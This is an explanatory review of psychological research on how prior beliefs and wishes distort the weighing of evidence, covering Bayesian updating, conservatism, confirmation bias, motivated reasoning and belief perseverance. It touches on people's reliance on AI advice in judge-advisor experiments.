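# How prior beliefs distort the weighing of evidence, and what this means for trust in AI outputs

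## What does it mean to weigh belief above evidence?

People interpret new information in light of what they already believe, and sometimes what they would like to be true. Psychologists have studied this for more than half a century, chiefly as confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and belief perseverance. In experiments, they examine how much people change their opinions when given new facts, which facts people look for, and what remains of a belief once the grounds for it are gone. The subject has become more practical now that many people ask questions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots. A chatbot's answer is evidence of varying quality, and the person who receives it has to decide how much it should change their existing opinion.

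Calling that decision biased requires a standard for how much the opinion should change. Researchers usually take this standard from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory.

### Bayes' rule and the bookbag experiment

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that 75% equals odds of 3 to 1 and 50% equals even odds. In this form the rule is:

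posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express a person's prior belief, which is how likely she thinks the claim is before she sees a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence has no bearing on the matter, a ratio above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The posterior odds are those she should hold afterwards. (The usual statement of the theorem is P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D), for a hypothesis H and data D. Writing it once for H and once for the rival hypothesis, and then dividing one line by the other, removes P(D) and leaves the product above.)

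Bayes' rule multiplies a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and it sets no limit on the prior odds. If the likelihood ratio is 30, someone who began at even odds should end at about 97%, while someone who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 should end at about 3%. They still disagree sharply, but neither has made a mistake, so a strong prior belief is not in itself a bias. People are biased when they multiply their prior odds by a different ratio from the one the evidence warrants.

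*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968) gives a standard illustration. One bookbag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that this is the mostly red bag?

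A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other bag, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. The draws are independent, so the ratios multiply: (7/3)^8 × (3/7)^4 = (7/3)^4, which is about 30. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so only the surplus of four red chips affects the result. The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are about 30 to 1, which is a 97% probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

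Most people answered around 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. A single red chip would justify those odds, so people treated a surplus of four red chips as if it were one. We can measure this shortfall by supposing that a person multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio raised to some power c. Then c = 1 is Bayes' rule, c = 0 means that she ignores the evidence, and the typical bookbag answer has c = 1/4. Edwards summarised many such experiments by saying that opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the correct amount, but that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should.

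Participants in these experiments had no reason to hope for the red bag, so the proposed explanations don't involve wishful thinking. In *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (1969), the psychologist Wesley Du Charme described two existing explanations and added his own. Under "misperception", people misjudge how diagnostic each chip is but combine their wrong ratios correctly. Under "misaggregation", they judge each chip correctly but fail to multiply the ratios. Edwards thought misaggregation was a major cause, and probably the main one. The evidence for it came from experiments that asked people for likelihood ratios as well as final odds. When researchers combined participants' own ratios using Bayes' rule, the results were closer to the correct answer than the participants' final odds. This held in simulated military intelligence work, medical diagnosis and abstract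 laboratory tasks.

Du Charme pointed to facts that neither account explained, such as that people revised almost correctly on the first item in a sequence but too little on later ones. He proposed that people process the data well enough but avoid stating extreme numbers. In his first experiment, participants revised almost optimally when the odds were between 1 to 10 and 10 to 1, and too little outside that range. When he set different prior odds, the accurate range moved to centre on those. This response bias can hardly explain all of the bookbag result, though, because an answer of 70% is odds of only 7 to 3, well inside the range in which Du Charme's participants were accurate.

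More recent work has also found that people change their beliefs too much when evidence is weak. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, observed that earlier experiments had hardly ever used weak evidence. In a survey of the field covering over 500 experimental conditions of the simplest kind, every signal pointed the right way at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people single signals of 16 different strengths, always starting from even odds. When signals were right at least two thirds of the time, people changed their beliefs too little, as in the older studies. When signals were right less than 60% of the time, people changed their beliefs too much, and they treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were.

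Augenblick and colleagues favour the explanation that people perceive a signal's strength imprecisely, so their impressions drift toward a middling strength. They estimate that the crossover from overreaction to underreaction comes at signals that are right 64% of the time. By the same estimates, people who see a single chip from the 70/30 bag should say about 68% instead of 70%, a trivial error. Most of the shortfall in the bookbag experiment must then arise when people combine many chips. This fits misaggregation, and a further treatment did find that participants reacted too little to the number of signals. The errors also had practical consequences, since participants who could buy signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

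A laboratory task with small payments may exaggerate such errors, so Augenblick and colleagues also examined over five million transactions in a sports betting market and about four million daily prices of stock-index options. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the day's news revealed little about it. Close to the outcome, when news was more informative, prices moved too little relative to what traders were learning. This support is indirect, because market prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, but it makes the pattern hard to dismiss as a product of the laboratory.

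### Telling the biases apart

Writers often confuse the slow updating seen in bookbag experiments with other phenomena. A woman who is convinced that a vitamin prevents colds might read a careful trial that found no effect and stay convinced. We can't tell why from that alone, and an experimenter would have to vary something to find out.

If the cause is slow updating, she would also have adjusted her belief too little after a trial that favoured the vitamin, and she would update just as slowly about bags of chips. The exponent c would then be below 1 and the same for evidence on either side.

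Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, whether or not one wishes it to be true. In reading evidence, the bias shows when a favourable trial moves a person more than an equally strong unfavourable one. An experimenter can test for this with poker chips by waiting until a participant leans toward one bag, then comparing her response to the next chip that supports that bag with her response to the next chip that counts against it. Du Charme reported that several experiments had found people readier to change their estimates after a confirming item, a pattern known as the inertia effect, but he and a colleague had also found the reverse. The early evidence for a one-sided reading of neutral material is therefore mixed. Giving everyone the same chips cannot reveal bias in seeking or remembering evidence. To study those, the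 experimenter has to let people choose what to look at, or ask them afterwards what they recall.

Belief bias concerns logic, where there are no odds to revise. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Take this syllogism (an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises):

All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

Many people accept it, but the conclusion does not follow. If "mosses" replaces "roses", the form is the same and both premises are still true, but the conclusion is false. The test for belief bias is to change an argument's content, keep its form and see whether people judge its validity differently. In experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, participants asked to judge only validity accepted 80% of arguments with believable conclusions and 33% of those with unbelievable ones. They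 accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 41% of the invalid ones, so logic had some influence, but believability had more. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that believability had more influence when people had to answer quickly, which suggests that checking the logic takes an effort that people do not always make. The woman with the vitamin would show belief bias if she found fault with the trial's reasoning but accepted the same reasoning in a trial whose conclusion she liked.

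Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. It is the hardest of these to isolate, because people tend to wish for what they believe and to believe what they wish for. An experimenter can separate the two by giving people with the same prior belief and the same evidence different stakes in the answer, for instance by making the conclusion unwelcome to a random half of them. Another way is to find cases where belief and wish point in opposite directions. A patient who expects bad test results but hopes for good ones is an example. If good news arrives, confirmation bias would lead him to doubt it, since it contradicts his expectation, whereas motivated reasoning would lead him to accept it too readily. (The classic experiments, which the next section describes, mostly used people whose beliefs and wishes coincided or gave them a stake in the result.)

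Finally, belief perseverance is keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Suppose the woman's conviction came from one early trial, which its investigators later withdrew because they had invented the data. Her odds should return to what they were before she read it. If she still believes more strongly than similar people who never saw the trial, the discredited evidence is still influencing her. Wanting the belief to be true may contribute to perseverance but isn't necessary for it. Augenblick and colleagues cite one experiment in which people reacted too little to strong signals and even less to their retraction, and another in which people reacted too much to the retraction of certain information.

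More than one of these may operate in a person at once. Not every asymmetry in how people weigh evidence is an error, because someone with good grounds for a belief may also have good grounds for doubting a report that contradicts it. A later section returns to this argument.

### Trust, reliance and the judge-advisor design

When the evidence is an AI's output, researchers study both trust and reliance, which should be kept separate. Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that the output is correct, and reliance is whether the person adopts, adjusts or ignores it. Questionnaires measure trust, but researchers have to observe behaviour to measure reliance. A clerk with two minutes for each case may doubt a system and still adopt all its suggestions, while a specialist may think highly of the same system and seldom change a decision because of it. A study that reports only trust ratings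 therefore does not show what its participants would have done with the output.

Overreliance is following AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. To observe either one, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered alone. Most of the AI experiments in the following sections measure this with a judge-advisor design, in which a person answers, receives advice and then answers again.

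In a typical trial, the participant, called the judge, sees a question with a known answer, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. She gives a first answer and often rates her confidence in it. The experimenter then shows her the advice, which may come from a real AI model, a script that participants take for an AI, or a human posing as an AI. With a script, the experimenter can decide how often the advice is wrong. The judge can then keep or change her answer, and she rates her confidence again. In many studies she answers a series of questions this way and earns a bonus for correct final answers.

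With two possible answers, the trials on which judge and advisor disagree fall into four kinds:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance: she follows good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance: she keeps her own correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

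When the answer is a number, such as a distance in kilometres, the judge can also move part of the way, and the experimenter records how much of the gap she closes. The formulas and their problems come later.

The first answer makes it possible to tell whether a judge who ends up agreeing with the AI adopted its view or already held it. But asking for that answer also makes the situation somewhat artificial. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas chatbot users often see the AI's answer before forming their own.

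The table classifies outcomes, and a sensible decision can have a bad outcome. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time whichever city is larger, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. Its advice then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a judge is 70% sure of the first city and the AI chooses the second, she should divide her odds of 7 to 3 by 4. That leaves her 37% sure of the first city, so she should switch. A judge who starts out 90% sure should drop to 69% and keep her answer. If the AI is right on that question, the second judge's decision counts as underreliance, even though she used her information correctly. Researchers therefore look at patterns over many trials, and at whether people follow the AI more on questions where it is more likely to be right.

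When the AI agrees with the judge, her answer usually stays the same, so only her confidence ratings can show an effect. Some increase in confidence is reasonable. On the same assumptions, the judge who was 70% sure should become 90% sure when the AI names the same city. That calculation assumes the AI was free to disagree. If it would have endorsed whichever city she chose, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should still be 70% sure.

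## Do people reason toward the conclusions they want?

Early social psychologists assumed that people tend to believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s critics objected that every experiment offered as proof had another explanation. Suppose a student fails a test of social sensitivity and then calls the test worthless. He may be protecting his pride. But if he has good grounds for thinking himself sensitive, his prior belief alone gives him a reason to doubt the test. Researchers could explain almost any finding either way, and some theorists concluded that experiments could not settle which explanation was right.

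In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) thought the dispute had lasted so long partly because researchers had not asked how a wish could change a conclusion. She proposed that wishes affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a question, and that the person then reasons from that selection in the ordinary way.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for reasoning under either goal, but most researchers now use the term only for directional goals.

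Experimenters study accuracy goals by giving people more reason to be right without making any one answer more attractive. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people judge guilt in a simulated murder trial, and told some of them that they would have to justify their judgments to others. People who were told this before they read the evidence were less swayed by the order in which it appeared. Telling people after they had read the evidence, but before they gave their judgments, had no effect, which suggests that the warning changed how they read and not just how cautiously they answered.

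Trying to be accurate helps only if a person has a better method. In a 1989 study by Tetlock and Boettger, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone were more easily swayed by irrelevant details. They apparently thought harder about everything, including those details.

In Kunda's theory, people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They think their judgment is objective because they don't notice that their wish influenced what came to mind, or that a different wish might have led them to justify the opposite conclusion.

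Kunda found evidence for this limit in experiments where people moved toward a welcome conclusion but stopped well short of it. She and Rasyid Sanitioso led students to think that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed academically. The students then saw more of the favoured trait in themselves. But most were extraverts to begin with, and they still described themselves as extraverts when led to think introversion was better for success. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as a lot of fun. Ratings of the task rose from about −0.45 to 1.35 on a scale with a maximum of 5, still far below what those people had just said aloud. Kunda argued that people consulted their real memories and attitudes, which allowed their views to shift but not reverse.

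### Search, memory and scrutiny

People can favour the conclusion they want by choosing what to read. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis first published in 2009, pooled experiments that let people choose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. People moderately preferred the supporting information, by about a third of a standard deviation.

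People do not always seek out information that supports the option they prefer, but they may still evaluate what they find in its favour. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of people choosing between options. Participants who already leaned toward one option did not look for information in its favour, and most said they had sought a balance of positive and negative points. However, their evaluations of that information favoured the option they preferred, both before and after they chose.

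People can also search their own memories for evidence. Kunda, Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong told students that either introversion or extraversion was desirable, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. Students told that introversion was desirable produced more memories of introverted behaviour, and produced them faster, than students told that extraversion was. In other experiments, people who had just read that brushing their teeth or drinking caffeine was unhealthy reported having done it less often lately. Those reports are harder to interpret, because people may have changed their attitude first and then guessed their past behaviour from it.

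What people want to conclude may also affect which rules of inference they use. In a well-known puzzle, a witness names the colour of a cab that fled an accident. Usually, the witness is said to be right 80% of the time, and 15% of the city's cabs are that colour. Prior odds of 15 to 85 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 4 give odds of 12 to 17, so the probability that the cab was the colour named is about 41%. People typically ignore the share of cabs and answer close to 80%. In 1987 Ginossar and Trope asked participants to answer as if they were the lawyer for the accused cab company. These participants did consider the share of cabs, and gave considerably lower estimates when it was low. Kunda pointed out that playing a lawyer may simply have made people think harder, and that the study could not show whether they would have ignored the share of cabs when it hurt their client.

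The best-known evidence that people scrutinise unwelcome conclusions more harshly comes from experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert described two of them in a summary reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and watched for it to turn green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was bad news for participants hoping for green and good news for the rest. Those hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less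 accurate.

In the other experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information on cards, which they turned over one at a time until they felt sure. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going in search of something good. Thomas Gilovich had described the same difference in standards a year earlier, saying that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one.

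The objection from the 1970s applies here too. A healthy young person has good reason to expect a clean result, so some of the extra waiting may come from a sensible prior belief. Kunda had tried to address this problem in 1987 by giving men and women an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although heavy and light consumers among them presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women. Among the women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious. Prior beliefs alone would not explain why the effect appeared only in people the article gave reason to worry, so this is stronger evidence of a motive than the saliva test.

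A later study by Sherman and Kunda shows how people justify such doubts. Participants read a detailed account of research on caffeine and a serious disease. Those who found the conclusion threatening listed fewer strengths in the method and rated all its parts as less sound, though they still recognised which parts were stronger. People can therefore read carefully and still be biased. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports similar results from two experiments, in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their prior beliefs, did more to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. Because these experiments compared arguments by their fit with prior beliefs, they show confirmation bias but not necessarily that people wanted a particular conclusion to be true.

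### The death-penalty experiment

Most discussions of biased reading go back to Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They expected people with strong opinions to accept confirming evidence at face value and criticise disconfirming evidence, which they called biased assimilation. They also predicted attitude polarization, in which two opposed groups move further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

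Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deterred crime and the other that it did not. One study compared crime rates over time and the other compared different places. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion and which study students read about first.

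Each student first read a card with a study's result and rated how much it had changed his or her opinion. A second card then described the method and others' criticisms of it. The student rated the study, explained the ratings in writing, and again reported any change of opinion. Each student then repeated the procedure with the other study. All ratings ran from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
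|---|---|---|
| How well the pro-deterrence study was done | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well the anti-deterrence study was done | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the pro-deterrence study was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the anti-deterrence study was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support, pro-deterrence result card only | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Reported change in support, anti-deterrence result card only | −0.7 | −0.9 |
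| Reported change in support, both studies in full | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Each group thought better of the study that agreed with it. Opponents rated even the study on their own side at only about zero, but they rated the other one much lower. After seeing both studies, supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed.

After seeing only the result cards, both groups reported moving toward support for the death penalty when the result was favourable and away from it when the result was unfavourable. Their views diverged only once they had the details and criticisms. Kunda took this as support for her theory, since people accepted unwelcome evidence until they had a way to refute it. She also noted that the experimenters had supplied the criticisms, so the study could not show whether people would think of them unaided.

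Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment, using data from 118 people who took part online in 2014. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points better conducted than the other, compared with 3.1 in the original. Opponents favoured the anti-deterrence study by 2.8 points, compared with 1.8. Biased assimilation therefore reappeared 35 years later in a different population. The reported changes of opinion also reappeared and were larger, at 2.6 points for supporters and −3.1 for opponents. However, the detail that Kunda relied on did not reappear, because opponents reported almost no movement toward the death penalty after the favourable result card alone (−0.4), and supporters reported almost none away from it after the unfavourable one (0.2).

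Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the claim that mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart. In the original procedure, all participants read both studies, so no comparison group saw different evidence. Participants also estimated their own change in belief, and a supporter who reported feeling more convinced may have been expressing his overall view rather than a real shift. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received on each side, people's beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence, whatever they had believed at the start.

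Earlier studies also suggested that polarization occurred less reliably than biased assimilation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues, and found polarization on capital punishment in the attitude changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and then formed a view. They concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

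The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people judge a study's quality partly by its conclusion, but much weaker evidence that contrary facts strengthen the beliefs they contradict. It doesn't show that people judge this way because of what they want, since supporters and opponents also differed in what they already believed. Benoît and Dubra (2016) even argue, in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, that polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of evidence, a possibility that a later section examines.

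### Does skill with numbers make bias worse?

If biased people need arguments to defend their conclusions, those who are better at finding arguments might be more biased. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this possibility in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* with a problem in reading data. They wanted to know why the public keeps disagreeing about risks even when good scientific evidence is widely available. The journal version (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations. The "science comprehension thesis" is that people lack knowledge and reasoning skill. The "identity-protective cognition thesis" is that people have the skill, but conflict between cultural groups prevents them from using it properly.

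About 1,100 American adults took a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Each then saw one table of results. In one version the table described a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who did not. Answering correctly requires comparing proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who did not use it, so the cream group did worse. Looking only at the 223 cream users who got better can suggest that the cream works. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers favoured the cream.

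Two other versions used the same numbers for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The outcome was a fall or rise in crime instead of a change in the rash. Many participants now had a view about the answer, because people on the American left generally favour such bans and people on the right generally oppose them.

On the skin cream problem, more numerate participants were more often right, and politics made little difference. On the gun ban problem, participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The science comprehension thesis predicts that this gap will shrink as numeracy rises, but it grew. Less numerate participants were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among highly numerate participants, the gap was about 45 points.

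Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting the tempting answer when it pleased them and looking again to work out the proportions when it did not. The participants who kept watching the test strip behaved similarly, except that here a second look helps only those who can do the calculation. The claim spread widely because it seemed to mean that teaching people to reason better would deepen political conflict.

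However, the claim rested on a comparison within a comparison, and such estimates need very large samples. Dividing 1,100 people among four versions of a table and two political sides leaves about 140 in each group. The most numerate tenth of each group would be about 14 people.

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues repeated the test on a large scale, with criteria for success fixed in advance. People still tended to give answers that suited their politics, but the researchers did not find good evidence that this tendency grew with numeracy in the way the theory predicted. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large sample of Americans selected at random from the population and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

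These replications still find the political gap, including among the most numerate people, but they remove most of the support for the idea that numerical skill widens it. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. A participant might work out correctly that the data contradict her side and still give the answer that favours it. To separate such partisan answering from misreading, Khanna and Sood in 2018 announced a reward for accuracy only after participants had seen the numbers. Other researchers have announced it beforehand, when it can also affect how carefully people read.

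### Is the problem motive or lack of reflection?

The political gap extends beyond tables about guns. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The experiments tested whether people evaluate otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports their political side. A typical study might describe the same research method to everyone and vary only which party's position the result favours.

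The average correlation between how well a result fit people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is a modest but consistent bias. It was about the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255), although some psychologists had expected conservatives to be more biased. These figures cover only how people evaluate information, and Ditto et al. recognise that people may also choose or remember information in a partisan way.

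In a 2019 paper, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that lack of reflection explains belief in false news better than motivated reasoning does. They showed true and false political headlines to more than 3,400 people online and asked how accurate each one was. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents is the answer that comes to mind first.

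Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored higher on this test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, including headlines that suited their politics. If people used their reasoning ability to defend their side, high scorers should instead have been especially good at talking themselves into false headlines that favoured it. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people who believe false news mostly do so because they fail to stop and think.

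Their evidence counts against the idea that reflection serves mainly to protect beliefs, and it agrees with the failed replications of motivated numeracy. But it is correlational, and people who do well on such puzzles may also know more about the news. Many of the false headlines were also blatantly inaccurate, so believing them was hard to justify. Reflective people could make fewer mistakes overall and still make more of them when the truth is unwelcome. Testing for that requires comparing the same people's accuracy on welcome and unwelcome facts.

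### Harder topics, stronger motives

Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, made that comparison with broadly representative samples from Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. Participants took a news quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality and science, with the science questions including controversial and conspiratorial claims about public health. The researchers used survey questions to classify each participant as neutral or leaning to one side on each topic. They measured motivated reasoning as the difference between the probability of answering correctly when the truth suited a participant's views and the probability when it did not.

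Cefala and colleagues assume, following Kunda, that people want both to be right and to have their views confirmed. In their model, a correct answer is worth 1 to a person if it fits her views and 1 − v if it conflicts with them. A wrong answer is worth 0. The number v, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of her directional motive, which is her desire to have her views confirmed.

A simple case shows why difficulty should matter. Suppose a news item is as likely to be true as false, and a woman's impression of it is right with probability q. Her impression goes against her views. If she reports it, she can expect q(1 − v). If she gives the answer she prefers, she can expect 1 − q. She therefore gives the preferred answer whenever

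q/(1 − q) < 1/(1 − v)

The left side is the likelihood ratio of her impression. If v is 0.5, she overrides any impression that is right less than two thirds of the time and accepts any that is right more often. On an easy question q is close to 1 and she follows the evidence, whereas on a hard question the same motive decides the answer. This puts Kunda's limit into numbers: a wish has more influence where the evidence leaves more room for doubt. (In the full model people also choose how precise an impression to form.)

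The results fit this pattern. Participants showed considerably more motivated reasoning than Pennycook and Rand's did, and Cefala and colleagues attribute the difference to having asked harder questions. The two studies also differed in country and in how they measured people's leanings, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. An experiment that varied only question difficulty would test it better.

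Both sides of the dispute about ability were partly right. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and those with more education, answered more questions correctly, including questions whose answers contradicted their views. But across all topics combined, ability did not noticeably change how much more accurate participants were about welcome facts than unwelcome ones.

On the science topic, however, better-educated participants did no better overall and showed more motivated reasoning. They also tended to hold stronger opinions on the subject, and Cefala and colleagues suggest that views about science matter more to the identity of highly educated people. Kahan's idea may therefore hold for some topics even though it failed as a general rule.

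Participants then retook the quiz with a new report on each item that was informative but sometimes wrong. Most were reluctant to change their answers at all, especially when the report contradicted an answer that suited their views, so their mistakes did not come only from having heard one side of the news. Some participants overestimated how well they had done on the quiz, which also made them respond less to the reports. Motivated reasoning was weaker among people with more confidence in public institutions and stronger among those who voted for extremist parties.

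### What counts as a motive?

The exception for science raises the question of which wishes are strong enough to distort reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists this among three unsettled questions: what conditions produce motivated reasoning, which mental processes lead to the biased judgment, and how researchers can tell that a bias came from a motive.

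Kunda held that any wish about the outcome can bias reasoning. A coffee drinker might doubt a health warning simply because she enjoys coffee. An alternative view is that wishes distort reasoning only when they touch a person's identity. On this view, she doubts the warning because she thinks of herself as a coffee drinker. Hutmacher and colleagues consider relevance to identity the most promising measure of how much bias to expect. But they also cite experiments in which people showed similar biases while learning abstract tasks with no personal meaning, and nobody yet knows whether the same mechanism causes the bias in both cases.

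Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Some measure a person's attitude to the issue at hand, such as a climate policy. Others measure the broader ideology or worldview behind it, which might explain why the same person resists evidence on several unrelated subjects. But people who share an ideology can disagree on a particular issue. A conservative who strongly supports climate policy would have the opposite directional goal from the one a researcher would infer from her politics. The choice of measure also affects how one might try to persuade people. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that a conservative may respond better to the idea of protecting God's creation than to criticism of capitalist growth, because the religious argument does not require a change of worldview.

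Their question about identifying motives goes back to the objection Kunda set out to answer. In studies of political attitudes, people who want different conclusions usually start with different beliefs as well. Kunda's caffeine study came closer than most to separating what people wanted to conclude from what they already believed.

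## Why do beliefs survive when their evidence is withdrawn?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants arrived with their own beliefs, so nobody could say exactly how much those beliefs should have changed. Researchers who study belief perseverance avoid this problem by creating the belief themselves. They give people false evidence, let them form an opinion from it, and then reveal that they made the evidence up. If people who saw opposite false evidence still disagree afterwards, their beliefs have persevered.

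### The debriefing experiments

Psychologists who deceive participants are expected to explain the deception afterwards, which they call debriefing. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) tested whether debriefing undoes the deception's effects, using 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants read pairs of suicide notes, one real and one fake, and tried to pick out the real ones, a task that supposedly measured their social sensitivity. The experimenters then gave each participant a score unrelated to her answers, telling some that they had got 24 pairs out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10.

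The experimenters later revealed that they had assigned the scores at random. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that participants understood and accepted this. Even so, those given high scores continued to rate their ability more highly, and to expect to do better in future, than those given low scores.

Wishful thinking cannot explain this, because participants with low scores kept an unflattering belief about themselves. In the second experiment, observers watched a participant do the task and overheard her debriefing. They also kept their first impression of her ability, although their own pride was not at stake. People can therefore hold on to a discredited belief without wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

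Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, in which the experimenter added an explanation of how impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of themselves.

Later work on memory also suggests that the content of a debriefing matters. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 373 students a short video of a theft, then asked some of them leading questions. One question mentioned a woman's red jacket, which was grey in the video. About a week later, some students endorsed the false details despite having had a typical debriefing. In a second experiment, with 439 people, a fuller debriefing eliminated the effect of the false details when it named and described them.

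A debriefing can also change what people believe without erasing what they seem to remember. Greenspan and Loftus describe an earlier study in which interviewers led people to "remember" a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, one participant accepted his father's word that there had been no ride, but added, "I really still have images of the balloon." Of the people who had developed a false memory, 38% still had the memory after the debriefing but no longer believed it.

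### Explanations that outlast their evidence

Anderson and colleagues suspected that beliefs survive because people explain new facts to themselves, and the explanation does not depend on the facts that prompted it. In their example, someone finds fossils in a region, and a scientist works out why early humans might have lived there. If the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence, his reasons still make it seem likely that early humans lived there.

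To test this, the researchers gave Stanford undergraduates booklets about two firefighters, one who had succeeded in the job and one who had failed. The booklets included each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. In half the booklets the successful firefighter preferred risks, and in the other half he preferred caution. Each student wrote a page explaining the relationship between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of the students then read that the researchers had invented the information and did not know the true relationship. A control group received no information about which firefighter had succeeded.

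All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would make the risky choice on five new questions. Among debriefed students, those whose booklets favoured risk expected good firefighters to choose it 31.7 percentage points more often than bad ones, while those whose booklets favoured caution expected good firefighters to choose it 5.5 points less often. The control group fell between them, at 19.4 points more often. The two debriefed groups therefore differed by about 37 points, compared with 53 points between the groups that were not debriefed. About 70% of the effect survived the debriefing, although it rested on two invented cases.

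Everyone in that experiment was asked for an explanation, so the results could not show whether explaining mattered. In a second experiment, with 60 students, only some were asked for one. The numbers below are again the expected difference in risky choices between good and bad firefighters.

| | Cases favoured risk | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no written explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
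| Written explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Debriefing, no written explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

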